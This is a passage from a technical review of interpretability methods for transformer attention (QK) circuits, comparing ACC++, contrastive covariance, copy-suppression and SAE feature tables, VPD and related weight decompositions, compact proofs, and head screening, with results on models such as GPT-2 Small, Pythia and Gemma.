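As an outside check, Franco and colleagues compared the traced circuits with published ones. They measured precision, the share of a traced circuit that also appears in the reference circuit, and recall, the share of the reference circuit that the trace includes. ACC++ did about as well as ACC, and its circuits overlapped strongly with those from patching-based methods such as path patching and ACDC. The overlap supports ACC++'s choice of components but cannot confirm its choice of directions, because the reference circuits don't specify any. Some of the references are also incomplete, as Wang and colleagues found for their own circuit.

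### What the directions mean

To find out what a selected direction represents, Franco and colleagues pair it with the direction it interacts with most on the other side of the head. They then search 10,000 texts for the pairs of tokens that extend furthest along the two directions. They give the top 40 examples to one language model, which writes a short description. They give a second model 20 of those examples mixed with 20 random ones, and it labels which fit the description. They call a direction interpretable if the second model labels the top examples as fitting significantly more often than the random ones.

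| Model | Contributions tested | Interpretable | Median accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and earlier work reported 0.76 for SAE features. The directions are therefore harder to describe than SAE features, but obtaining them requires no training. The low share in Gemma raises concern about using the method on large models, although three models are too few to show that size is the cause.

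Descriptions that are too broad can pass this test because it compares with random examples, as do the tests of Friedman and colleagues. The test also doesn't check whether the description fits the prompt from which ACC++ took the direction.

The label "second item in a parallel pair" explains why head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" after "Jack and Kelly". The examples behind this label include computer code in which a line about "ballY" follows one about "ballX", and a medical text that mentions IRS-1 and then IRS-2. A second name in a pair is a plausible case of the same pattern. Franco and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write the labels for this and a few other prompts, so the percentages in the table don't apply to these labels.

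### One task, several circuits

A method that needs only one run per prompt can trace thousands of prompts. Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 indirect-object prompts and compared the resulting circuits at three levels of detail: the heads and MLPs in each circuit, the connections between them, and the singular direction each connection uses. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLPs but 658,944 possible combinations of a connection and a direction.

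Prompts grouped by name order in GPT-2 Small and by wording in Pythia-160M, and these groups became clearer as the level of detail increased. Prompts did not divide as cleanly in Gemma-2 2B, where those with the same name order tended to be closer together but many groups mixed different name orders and wordings.

Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit from each of the two groups in GPT-2 Small to see how much the inputs to each head differed. They summed everything each head received. For head 9.9, the cosine similarity between the two circuits' inputs was negative on the query side and near zero on the key side. Head 5.9 received nearly the same content in both circuits. In other cases, nearly the same content reached different heads, such as head 3.2 in one circuit and head 4.7 in the other.

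Some differences have a simple cause in the text. One of the wordings given to Pythia, "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a snack to", contains "to" twice. Its circuit includes an extra step at head 4.5, which seems to mark the final "to" as the one that introduces a noun phrase. The circuit for a similar wording with only one "to" doesn't include this step.

The pattern extends to translations. In mGPT, a multilingual model, mostly the same heads and MLPs appeared for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but the directions differed. Circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The average difference between two languages' circuits correlated with how much the languages differ in syntax (0.83) and in ancestry (0.88). Four languages give only six pairs, and three of the four descend from Latin, so much of the correlation may come from the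 difference between English and the other three.

Groups based on directions need some caution in models with rotary embeddings, such as Pythia. Each head in these models has a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens. ACC++ uses a single matrix per head by rotating the token vectors instead, which leaves every score unchanged, but the split between channels then depends on the tokens' positions in the text.

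Suppose a head has two channels, and a query and a key both point along channel 1, giving a score of 1. If both tokens move later in the text by the same amount, rotary position embeddings can turn both vectors by a quarter-circle. The score is still 1, but all of it now comes from channel 2. Adding a few words to the start of a prompt can therefore change the directions that ACC++ lists, even if the head is matching the same features. This might explain some of the grouping by wording in Pythia. GPT-2 doesn't use rotary embeddings, so this doesn't affect its grouping by name order.

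### What removing a direction tests

Each removal in ACC++ is a local counterfactual that calculates what one head would have done if nothing else had changed. Every link in a traced circuit passes this test by construction, but the chain as a whole may not. Suppose head A wrote the signal that made head B attend to "Sally", and B's output then made head C attend to "Sally" too. Removing A's signal moves B's attention to another token. If B copies much the same content from that token, C's attention will not change, even though the trace includes both links.

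Removing or amplifying some of the selected contributions while the model ran often changed how well it identified the indirect object. Franco and colleagues report that after these interventions, the residual stream's cosine similarity with the original stayed close to 0.99 and its length hardly changed, so the effects probably don't come from forcing the model into an extreme state. Singular directions also avoid a problem that DAS had in GPT-2 Small, because they contain no part that the head cannot read. These experiments cover only the indirect-object task.

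The threshold is harder to defend. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their rule, *k* divided by the number of available positions, works beyond the tasks they tried. The threshold falls as texts get longer, which could change what it means for part of a head's input to be in the circuit. If "Sally" has 0.84 of the attention, *k* is 2.5 and 20 positions are available, the threshold is 0.125, and the score for "Sally" has to fall by 3.6 points to reach it. With 1,000 positions, the threshold is 0.0025 and the score has to fall by 7.6 points. The circuit would then include about twice as much of the same head's input, even if the scores for the tokens that matter were the same.

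ACC++ also cannot trace through MLPs. In Gemma-2 2B, Franco and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". According to the trace, MLP 17 writes a feature at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to geographic associations at "Dallas", and the head then moves "Austin" to the end. The trace doesn't show what caused MLP 17 to write that feature. An earlier head, 16.3, combines "capital" with "is", and the MLP plausibly used this information, but ACC++ can't check. Since MLPs supply many of the features that heads match on, a trace can miss the most interesting step, which is how an MLP computes such a feature.

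### Finding a direction with matched prompts

ACC++ starts with directions and then asks what they mean. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a meaning and look for the directions that carry it. Suppose a head picks out the fruits in a list when the prompt asks for fruits. To find how it represents categories:

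1. Run the model on many such prompts and save the head's query at the last token and its keys at the list items.
2. Form matching pairs, in which the key belongs to the category in question, and non-matching pairs, in which it doesn't. Everything else should vary in the same way in both sets.
3. For each pair, multiply every number in the query by every number in the key. This gives a table of d_head by d_head products, written q kᵀ.
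4. Average the tables within each set and subtract:

difference = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

5. Apply the SVD to the difference. The number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the feature occupies, and the singular directions show where it lies among the queries and among the keys.

A head with two-number queries and keys shows why this works. Suppose the first number is 1 for fruit and −1 for animal, and the second carries something unrelated. The product of the two first numbers is 1 when the categories match and −1 when they differ. Each of the other three products has the same average over matching pairs as over differing pairs. Subtracting the differing-pair averages from the matching-pair averages therefore gives 2 in one cell and 0 in the rest, so category occupies only the first dimension.

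Lee and colleagues tested the method on small attention heads trained to retrieve an item that matched a query on two hidden variables, and they chose how many dimensions each variable had. When both variables fit into the head, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each. They then took the correct item and another item and swapped the parts of their keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

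When the variables together had more dimensions than the head, the head compressed them into overlapping directions, and the recovered numbers were wrong. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it treated the independent parts of each variable separately, though the experimenters had defined them as one feature. The method finds the feature that the contrast describes, which may not be the unit the head uses.

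### Categories and boxes in Llama

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In Llama, they used 2,000 prompts to analyse three heads that attend to list items from a requested category. Each of the five categories they tested, such as fruits or animals, occupied a single dimension. On 1,000 test prompts, swapping key content within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it. Swapping within a random five-dimensional subspace had far less effect. The swap did not move all of the attention, so the heads must also use other information.

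Another experiment used prompts that place nine objects in nine lettered boxes and then ask, for example, which box the jam is in. A head could find the box by the identity of the object, or by its order, if it has recorded that the jam came second. Lee and colleagues separated the two with different contrasts:

| What the head matches | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
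| Order | The box in the same place in the order as the object | The other boxes | 2 or 3 |
| Identity | The box of the object in the question | The box that would be correct if the question named another object | 9 or 10 |

Swapping either subspace moved part of the attention to a different box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces had almost no effect. The test prompts for order asked about objects that had not appeared in any question used to find the order subspace, which is evidence that this subspace carries order in general and can be reused on new prompts.

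Once researchers have a subspace for each feature, they can split any new score without another intervention. They divide the query into a part that carries order, a part that carries identity, and a remainder, and take the dot product of each with the key. The remainder's product is the part of the score that the two features don't explain. In one example, the head relied more on identity than on order, but order also added to the wrong box's score, which would have been hard to see in the attention pattern. If the subspaces overlap, the shared part is credited to whichever feature the researchers remove first, so the split is not unique.

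The swaps are better evidence of QK membership than a recorded attention pattern, and they use content that the model produced at another position in the same prompt. But they measure how one head's attention moves, not whether the model names a different box.

### Two sets of assumptions

| | Singular directions with ACC++ | Contrastive covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | The head's weights | The head's queries and keys on matched prompts |
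| Needed in advance | Nothing beyond the prompt and a threshold | A feature to look for, and a few thousand suitable prompts |
| Main assumption | Each important feature has roughly its own channel | The matching and non-matching pairs differ only in the feature |
| Coverage | Everything the head can read on one prompt | Only the chosen features, with a measurable remainder |
| Intervention in the running model | Removing or amplifying contributions, measured by the answer | Swapping parts of keys, measured by attention |
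| Largest language model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |

ACC++ can find a feature that nobody expected, but someone then has to work out what it is, and in Gemma the automatic descriptions passed for fewer than a third of the contributions. Contrastive covariance can find only features that someone thought to test, but their meaning is clear from the start if the contrast isolates the intended feature. If all the fruits in the prompts were short words and all the animals long ones, the method would find a direction for length as readily as one for category.

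The identity subspace is a difficult case for ACC++. A feature with nine or ten dimensions can spread over many channels, and it would then appear in a trace as several separately labelled contributions. The single dimensions for fruits and animals are easier cases. If the direction for fruits lay close to one of that head's singular directions, that would be direct evidence of alignment in a real model, for a feature whose meaning was already known.

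## What the weights show without any prompt

ACC++ takes its directions from a head's weights, but it needs a run on a prompt to find which directions matter. A researcher can also study the weights without a prompt, because W_QK gives a score for any two vectors. They can choose vectors that represent tokens or features, compute the score for each pair, and see which pairs the head would match. The resulting table applies to any text, as long as the chosen vectors resemble what the head receives when the model runs.

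### A table of tokens

In a one-layer attention-only model, the heads receive only token vectors, so the table is exact. A head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small reads a residual stream to which ten earlier layers have added, so the researcher has to guess which vectors to use.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues made a good guess at what one such head, 10.7, does. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

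If that account is right, the head's query should carry the token the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues therefore used unembedding vectors, the directions in the residual stream that raise each token's logit, as queries. As keys, they used the first MLP's output for each token on its own, because later parts of GPT-2 Small often rely on this more than on the original token vector. In 95.72 percent of the table's rows, the key that matched the predicted token scored higher than all of the roughly 50,000 others.

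GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so a head that matched similar vectors might have produced the same table. To check, McDougall and colleagues used the key vectors on the query side as well, and the matching tokens stood out much less. Head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, showed the opposite pattern.

The table can also help find heads. When McDougall and colleagues computed it for every head in GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly opposed the correct name on the indirect object identification task.

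It is far worse at predicting how much the head attends. McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9 percent of head 10.7's direct effect on the model's predictions, but the test behind that figure uses the attention weights from the real run, not the table's scores. The test replaces with an average what the head copies from all earlier tokens except the 5 percent that the model predicts most strongly, and it limits what the head may copy from that 5 percent. The first row below gives the result without that limit, and the other two come from a stricter test that recomputes the attention.

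| What determines where head 10.7 attends | Share of its effect that remains |
|---|---|
| Real attention weights, for the most strongly predicted 5% of earlier tokens | 95.2% |
| Only how strongly the query contains each key token's unembedding vector | 25% |
| The same, plus related word forms and two fitted numbers per vocabulary token | 61% |

Even the 61 percent needed about 100,000 fitted numbers, although McDougall and colleagues measured it on text they had not used for fitting.

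The stand-in vectors are part of the problem. On the examples where the head helped most, the tokens it attended to received an average attention weight of 0.21. Keeping only the part of their keys that came from the token itself lowered that weight by a median of 0.09. The stand-in for the query is also incomplete. On indirect-object prompts, the Name Movers' output influenced head 10.7 slightly more through directions perpendicular to the name's unembedding vector than along it. McDougall and colleagues don't know what those other directions represent.

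So the table showed the right rule but left out much of the input that determines how strongly the head applies it. A high rank in a row is only modest evidence of how the head attends, because the ranking compares pure token vectors one at a time, while attention depends on the size of the differences between mixed vectors.

Copy suppression also accounts for some of the compensation that makes ablations hard to interpret. When the Name Movers predict a name, head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, lower that name's logit. Removing the Name Movers leaves less to suppress, so the two heads suppress less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. When McDougall and colleagues ablated three Name Movers, copy suppression accounted for 39 percent of the compensation by later heads.

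### A table of features

A table built from SAE features instead of tokens can describe later layers better, because features can represent things other than the current token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* computes such tables for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. It computes the query and key that each feature in one layer would produce in each head of the next layer, then takes the dot product of every query with every key within each head. With 16,384 features, each head's table has about 268 million entries.

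The study applies the softmax to each row, as if every feature were a separate position in a text, so that keys compete for attention. It calls a feature a query specialist if ten keys together receive more than 95 percent of its simulated attention in at least one head. It calls a feature a key hub if the ten queries that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25 percent of their attention.

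All three models had such features at every depth, and each feature usually had its special role in only a few heads. In Gemma-2, the number of these features rose and fell every two layers, which matches the model's alternation between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it. Llama, which doesn't alternate, didn't show this pattern.

The study then removed individual features while the models ran, using the text on which each feature was most active. For comparison, it removed an ordinary feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention more than removing the ordinary feature in 93 to 100 percent of comparisons, typically by a factor of at least 43. Removing a key hub did so in 88 to 98 percent, typically by a factor of 9 to 37. This is good evidence that the table can be used to find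 features that influence attention. But the study removed one feature at a time, on text chosen to make its effect large, so the results are weaker evidence about whether the table's pairs are the ones that matter in ordinary text.

Three invented pairs show why the strongest entries may not be the most useful. A pair's contribution is its match strength multiplied by the two activations, in this case on the prompt about Aunt Sally.

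| Query feature and key feature | Match strength | Activations | Contribution to the score for "Sally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chemical formula" and "line of verse" | 0.90 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| "Aunt" and "name of aunt or uncle" | 0.25 | 3 and 4 | 3.0 |
| "English text" and "English text" | 0.10 | 5 and 5 | 2.5 |

The strongest match is between two features that may never occur together, which the weights alone can't show. The third pair adds about the same amount to every key's score in an English text, so the softmax cancels it. Only the second pair explains why the head attends to "Sally", but it would rank well below the first in a list sorted by match strength.

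The table also omits the SAE's constant term and reconstruction error, and it normalises each feature as though that feature were the entire residual stream. The formula leaves out the rotation that rotary embeddings apply, so the table doesn't account for position either.

### Learning which weights matter

Tables of tokens and features start with vectors that someone chose or trained for another purpose. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the weights themselves into parts, using ablation during training to decide what the parts should be. This method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

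VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each subcomponent measures how far its input extends along a direction V and outputs a direction U scaled in proportion. Singular directions have the same form, but VPD's directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, and VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents on any given input.

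A separate network, the causal importance function, estimates which ones those are. It gives every subcomponent a number from 0 to 1 at each position in a text, where 0 means that one could remove the subcomponent there without changing the model's predictions. VPD trains this network and the subcomponents together:

1. Run the original model on some text and save its predictions.
2. Use the causal importance function to estimate the importance of each subcomponent at each position.
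3. Choose a strength for each subcomponent between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full.
4. Run the model with the altered weights and penalise any change in its predictions.
5. Penalise high importance values, with an extra penalty for subcomponents that matter on many inputs.

Step 3 uses random or adversarial strengths to catch subcomponents whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that always removed all the "unimportant" subcomponents together would wrongly judge these two to be unimportant. Removing only one changes the score by 5, which exposes the mistake.

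An earlier version of the method drew the strengths at random. VPD also uses gradient ascent to find the strengths that most damage the predictions. A similar deliberate search had already exposed gaps in Wang and colleagues' circuit that random subsets missed.

VPD therefore intervenes mostly during training. Afterwards, the causal importance function can estimate which subcomponents matter in a new text without ablating each one.

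These estimates come closer to measuring sufficiency than necessity. In the earlier example, two features each supply 5 of the head's 12 points for "Sally". Suppose each feature's contribution came from its own subcomponent. If VPD marked both subcomponents as unimportant, the adversary could remove both and the attention to "Sally" would collapse. Marking one as important is enough to prevent that, and the penalty in step 5 discourages marking the other. The marked subcomponent would get an importance near 1, even though the head would still attend to "Sally" without it as long as the other one stayed.

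### How well the decomposition holds up

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were ever in use, and on average only 205 mattered at any one position.

The full set of subcomponents reproduced the model almost exactly, with a prediction loss of 2.72 against the original's 2.71. The loss was 2.84 with random ablations. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above 0, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The selected subcomponents therefore preserve much of the model's general behaviour but lose a good deal of what it learned later in training.

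Adversarial ablation is a harder test, and its result depends on how long the adversary searches. The table gives the KL divergence between the ablated and original models' predictions, which is 0 if the predictions are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 search steps, the model still produced partly sensible text. By 160 steps, the ablations had destroyed its predictions, although they had removed only weights that were supposed to be unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust at that level, but argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. An importance of 0 means that a subcomponent appeared unimportant under the ablations used in training, and a longer search can still find a combination of ablations in which it matters.

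A common complaint about SAEs is that their features tend to split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available VPD subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the count for transcoders grew roughly in line with dictionary size. A claim about a VPD subcomponent is therefore less likely to depend on the chosen dictionary size.

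### Reading attention from pairs of subcomponents

Because VPD divides both the query and the key weights, it also divides every attention score into pairs. Leaving out the division by √d_head, a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k contribute

contribution = (V_q · x_i) × (U_qᵀ R U_k) × (V_k · x_j)

to a head's score, where R is the rotation for the distance between the two positions. The first and last factors depend on the text. The middle one depends only on the head's weights and the distance, so researchers can calculate it in advance.

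Bushnaq and colleagues use the middle factor to calculate what they call static interaction strength. They scale it by the lengths of the V vectors and give it a sign that shows whether the pair usually raises or lowers the score. The sign comes from the subcomponents' average activations on text, so even this measure needs some data. Their second measure, data-dependent interaction strength, is the full contribution on a particular prompt.

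The model's second layer (layer 1) uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. That leaves 720 pairs to inspect, each with a strength for every head and distance, compared with hundreds of millions of pairs in a table of SAE features. Every subcomponent writes into the queries or keys of several of the layer's six heads, though some write mainly into one or two.

The clearest example is attention to recent tokens. Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 matter at nearly every position, and together they raise attention scores at short distances but have a weak or negative effect at longer ones. Head 1.1, which puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, has the largest share of both subcomponents, but the same pattern appears in other heads.

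Two tests support this reading:

- Ablating query subcomponent 316 while the model ran greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent made hardly any difference.
- Subtracting only the pair's contribution from the scores, a local counterfactual, removed the attention to recent tokens from the same heads.

The ablation is the stronger intervention, but it is less specific. Query subcomponent 316 also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, especially at longer distances, and ablating it removes that interaction too. The local counterfactual isolates the pair but omits how the rest of the model would respond. Together, the two tests are good evidence that several heads share one mechanism for attending to recent tokens, which studying the heads one at a time could have missed. Neither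 test measured how the shared mechanism affects the model's predictions.

Another query subcomponent, 308, shows why a feature's activity is a poor guide to its role in a QK circuit. It is active on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs such as "seems". But the causal importance function usually marks it as important only when the verb follows a word like "it", "there" or "here", and seldom after "she" or "they".

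The difference comes from the keys. Subcomponent 308 interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there" but also for "here" and "it". In "she is", the query is present but no key matches it. In "it is" or "there is", head 1.3, and to a lesser extent head 1.5, attends from the verb to the earlier word. This probably helps the model predict what follows, since "there is" and "she is" tend to have different continuations.

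The detector is crude, since a verb late in a text can attend to an "it" in an earlier, unrelated sentence. The evidence for the detector is also weaker than the evidence for recent tokens, because Bushnaq and colleagues found it by comparing examples, interaction strengths and importance values, and do not report ablating the pair.

### Reaching larger models

Training a decomposition against ablations takes a lot of computation. Two later studies report trouble getting VPD to work on larger models, and both propose alternatives.

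In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit between the two matrices depends on a few numbers in the input and affects a few numbers in the output. Finding the matrices requires a small sample of the model's activations, or none in one version, and no network has to be trained to learn which units matter. To find a circuit for a task, they rank the units with gradients and then test groups of them by ablation.

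This method reproduced the original model about as well as trained methods did, with less than 1 percent of the data they used. The resulting circuits also needed fewer connections to pass the same tests. Most of the comparisons replaced a single MLP matrix, in models of up to 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, but had to fine-tune the remaining parameters to keep errors from building up.

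The full replacement shows that attention matrices can be rewritten this way too. But the circuit tests ablate whole groups of units and measure the model's answers, so they don't show which query and key units together decide where a head attends. A unit with few connections also may not have a simple explanation. Individual numbers in the residual stream have no special role, so a unit that reads only five of them might still respond to a mixture of many features.

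*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations. Its method, ASPD, trains one sparse code that both reconstructs the activations, as an SAE does, and switches the parts of the weight matrix on and off. ASPD trains the parts to reproduce that matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

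Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD by asking a language model to pick out the one text in five that did not belong with a given part, a task where guessing would score 20 percent. ASPD scored 62 percent on Gemma-2-2B and 57 percent on Qwen-3-8B, while VPD scored 20 and 22 percent. Counting only VPD's more important activations improved its scores little. Yan and colleagues report that the original form of VPD did not reproduce single matrices well enough to include in their circuit comparisons.

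These results suggest that VPD doesn't yet transfer easily to large pretrained models. They come from developers of competing methods, though, and VPD balances five training terms, so its own developers might have got better results. Cao and colleagues also tested only one matrix in each model, and none was a query or key matrix.

One study of QK circuits in GPT-2 Small decomposed all 72 weight matrices. In head 5.5, an induction head, one query part responds to names and one key part responds to tokens that follow names. Deleting this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. Head 8.6 helps keep the Name Mover heads from attending to the repeated name, and deleting a different pair from its weights suppressed its pattern too.

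| | VPD | Sparse Weight Decomposition | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds the parts that matter on a prompt | A network trained against ablations | Gradients, followed by ablation | A sparse code shared with activation features |
| Largest model | 67 million parameters, all layers | 27 billion, one matrix | 8 billion, one matrix |
| Example of an intervention | Ablating one query subcomponent reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads | Ablating groups of units and measuring the model's answers | Removing one pair in each of two heads suppressed their patterns |

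In "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", the pair in head 5.5 would help the head attend from "Mary" to a token that follows a name. But the pair's contribution is a product of one number from the query and one from the key, so it cannot distinguish a matching name from a different one. In a text with several names, it would raise the score of every token that follows a name. Cao and colleagues note that they found no part for "token after John" and that some mechanisms may need a finer decomposition.

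### Guarantees that cover every input

VPD's adversary can show that a decomposition fails, but 160 steps of search might find a serious failure that 20 steps missed. A mathematical proof avoids the search by putting an upper limit on how bad the worst case can be.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved such limits for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. Each model has one layer and one attention head. Lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this becomes impossible as the inputs get longer.

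An explanation of the model allows a shorter proof. The head gives higher scores to larger numbers, and its OV circuit copies the number it attends to. To turn this into a guarantee:

1. Use the QK circuit to calculate the smallest lead that the largest number's score could have over the others.
2. Put that lead through the softmax to get the least attention the largest number could receive.
3. Use the OV circuit to calculate whether the correct answer must still have the highest logit.
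4. Count the inputs for which it must. The model's accuracy is at least that share.

The proof can fail to certify an input that the model gets right, but it cannot certify one that the model gets wrong.

The QK circuit makes step 1 difficult. In these models, nearly all of the score comes from a single channel in which larger keys score higher, whatever the query. The rest looks like noise. Computing the whole table of scores would give the exact size of the noise, but this takes many more operations as the vocabulary grows. A shorter proof computes the main channel and only bounds the rest.

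That limit is usually far too pessimistic. The table of scores is a product of several matrices, each with leftover noise. Unless the matrices are multiplied out, the proof has to allow for the noise in each one lining up with the noise in the next in the most harmful way. If each of four matrices makes the limit 1.5 times too large, the final limit is about five times too large.

Suppose the main channel gives the highest score a lead of 3 points over a single rival. The noise could lower the highest score and raise the rival's, so the guaranteed lead is 3 minus twice the limit on the noise.

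| Limit on the noise in each score | Guaranteed lead | Guaranteed attention on the largest number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The model could be the same in all three rows. Only the precision of the proof changes, and in the last row the proof is too imprecise to guarantee that the head prefers the right number. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs and found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. They identify this build-up of unstructured errors as a key obstacle to short proofs.

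The obstacle should be worse in a language model. Its heads match on many channels rather than one, its vocabulary is hundreds of times larger, and errors from one layer would feed into the next. A proof would also need a precise statement to prove, and "attends to the right token" has no agreed meaning for ordinary text, unlike "finds the largest number" for a list.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later applied the approach to other small networks, which learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the group of possible reorderings of five objects. For 45 percent of the networks trained on that group, the paper's explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent, and checking it was three times faster than trying every input. These networks have one hidden layer and no attention heads, so the proofs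 did not have to account for errors in a QK circuit.

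## Testing fewer heads: screening and simplified models

Proofs that cover every input have so far worked only for very small networks. To reduce the number of interventions in larger models, researchers can rank the heads with a measurement that takes little computation and intervene only on the top few, or they can change the model so that fewer parts carry the behaviour.

### Screening heads before ablating them

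In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu combines a ranking, a screen and a group ablation:

1. Run the model on a few thousand prompts, collect each head's outputs at the position where the answer is due, and measure how many directions those outputs spread over. Repeat this for checkpoints from the model's training, and rank the heads by their total.
2. Measure how strongly each head attends to the position that matters for the task. For induction, this is the position just after the earlier occurrence of the current token. Keep the heads that attend to it at least 50 times as much as to an average other position.
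3. Ablate all the remaining heads together, and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers.

The measure in step 1 is the participation ratio. An SVD of the collected outputs gives the share p_k of their total squared size that lies along each singular direction, and

participation ratio = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

If all the outputs lie along one direction, the ratio is 1. If they spread evenly over four directions, it is 4. If the four directions have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 2.6.

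A high ratio is weak evidence about the QK circuit, because a head's output can vary even if its attention pattern doesn't change. In a model with 124 million parameters, 23 of the 30 top-ranked heads simply attended to the current token or the one before it, and their outputs varied because the tokens did.

Xu tested seven model configurations. The smallest has 51 million parameters, and the largest, OLMoE, has 7 billion but uses about 1 billion for each token. The table shows how often four of the models completed a repeated pair of random tokens correctly.

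| Model | Heads in the circuit | Accuracy before | After ablating the circuit | After ablating random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 11 of 384 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia-1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Xu summarises these as circuits of three to six heads, although Pythia-410M needed 11. The ablations removed nearly all of the ability, but the models rarely gave the right token even before ablation. In OLMoE, ablating the random heads did almost as much damage as ablating the circuit.

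The random control can also vary a lot. In a related test on Pythia-1B, ablating one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4 to 36 percent. Eight more random sets averaged 8 percent, ranging from below 1 to 28. Xu could not explain the increase and recommends using at least five random sets when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

The ranking in step 1 helped little in the larger models. In Pythia-410M, only 3 of the 11 induction heads were in the ranking's top 30. In the three models with about a billion active parameters, more than half of the heads mostly attend to the first token, and early heads with no specific role dominate the ranking. Xu therefore applied the attention screen to every head in these models. The screen requires only ordinary runs, and a few group ablations then replace hundreds of single-head ones. But the ablations remove the heads' whole outputs, so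 they don't test the QK circuits separately.

### The right attention pattern in the wrong heads

Induction is well suited to an attention screen because the task almost defines the pattern. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) screened for four patterns that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from ablating the heads with each pattern.

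| Heads ablated | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction pattern | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the recipient's name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the giver's name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different pattern mattered most in each model. One head in Pythia-1B attends about 20 times as much to the recipient's name as to the giver's, the strongest such preference in any of the models. Yet ablating that head and four similar ones made Pythia slightly more accurate. Someone who looked only at attention would probably have called these five heads Name Movers.

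However, these heads matter when the heads that attend to the giver are ablated. Xu found that ablating both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the giver-attending heads alone, and made the model score the wrong name higher than the correct one on average.

The choice of outcome measure can also hide an effect. In OLMoE, ablating the heads that attend to the giver barely changed accuracy but reduced the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names from 3.95 to 0.95.

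The 82-point drop in Pythia-1B is large, but many later computations use information from previous-token heads, so removing them may have damaged much more than the mechanism for this task. The heads would still be necessary, but we would learn little from the drop about how the model picks out the recipient.

### Reading membership from the answer

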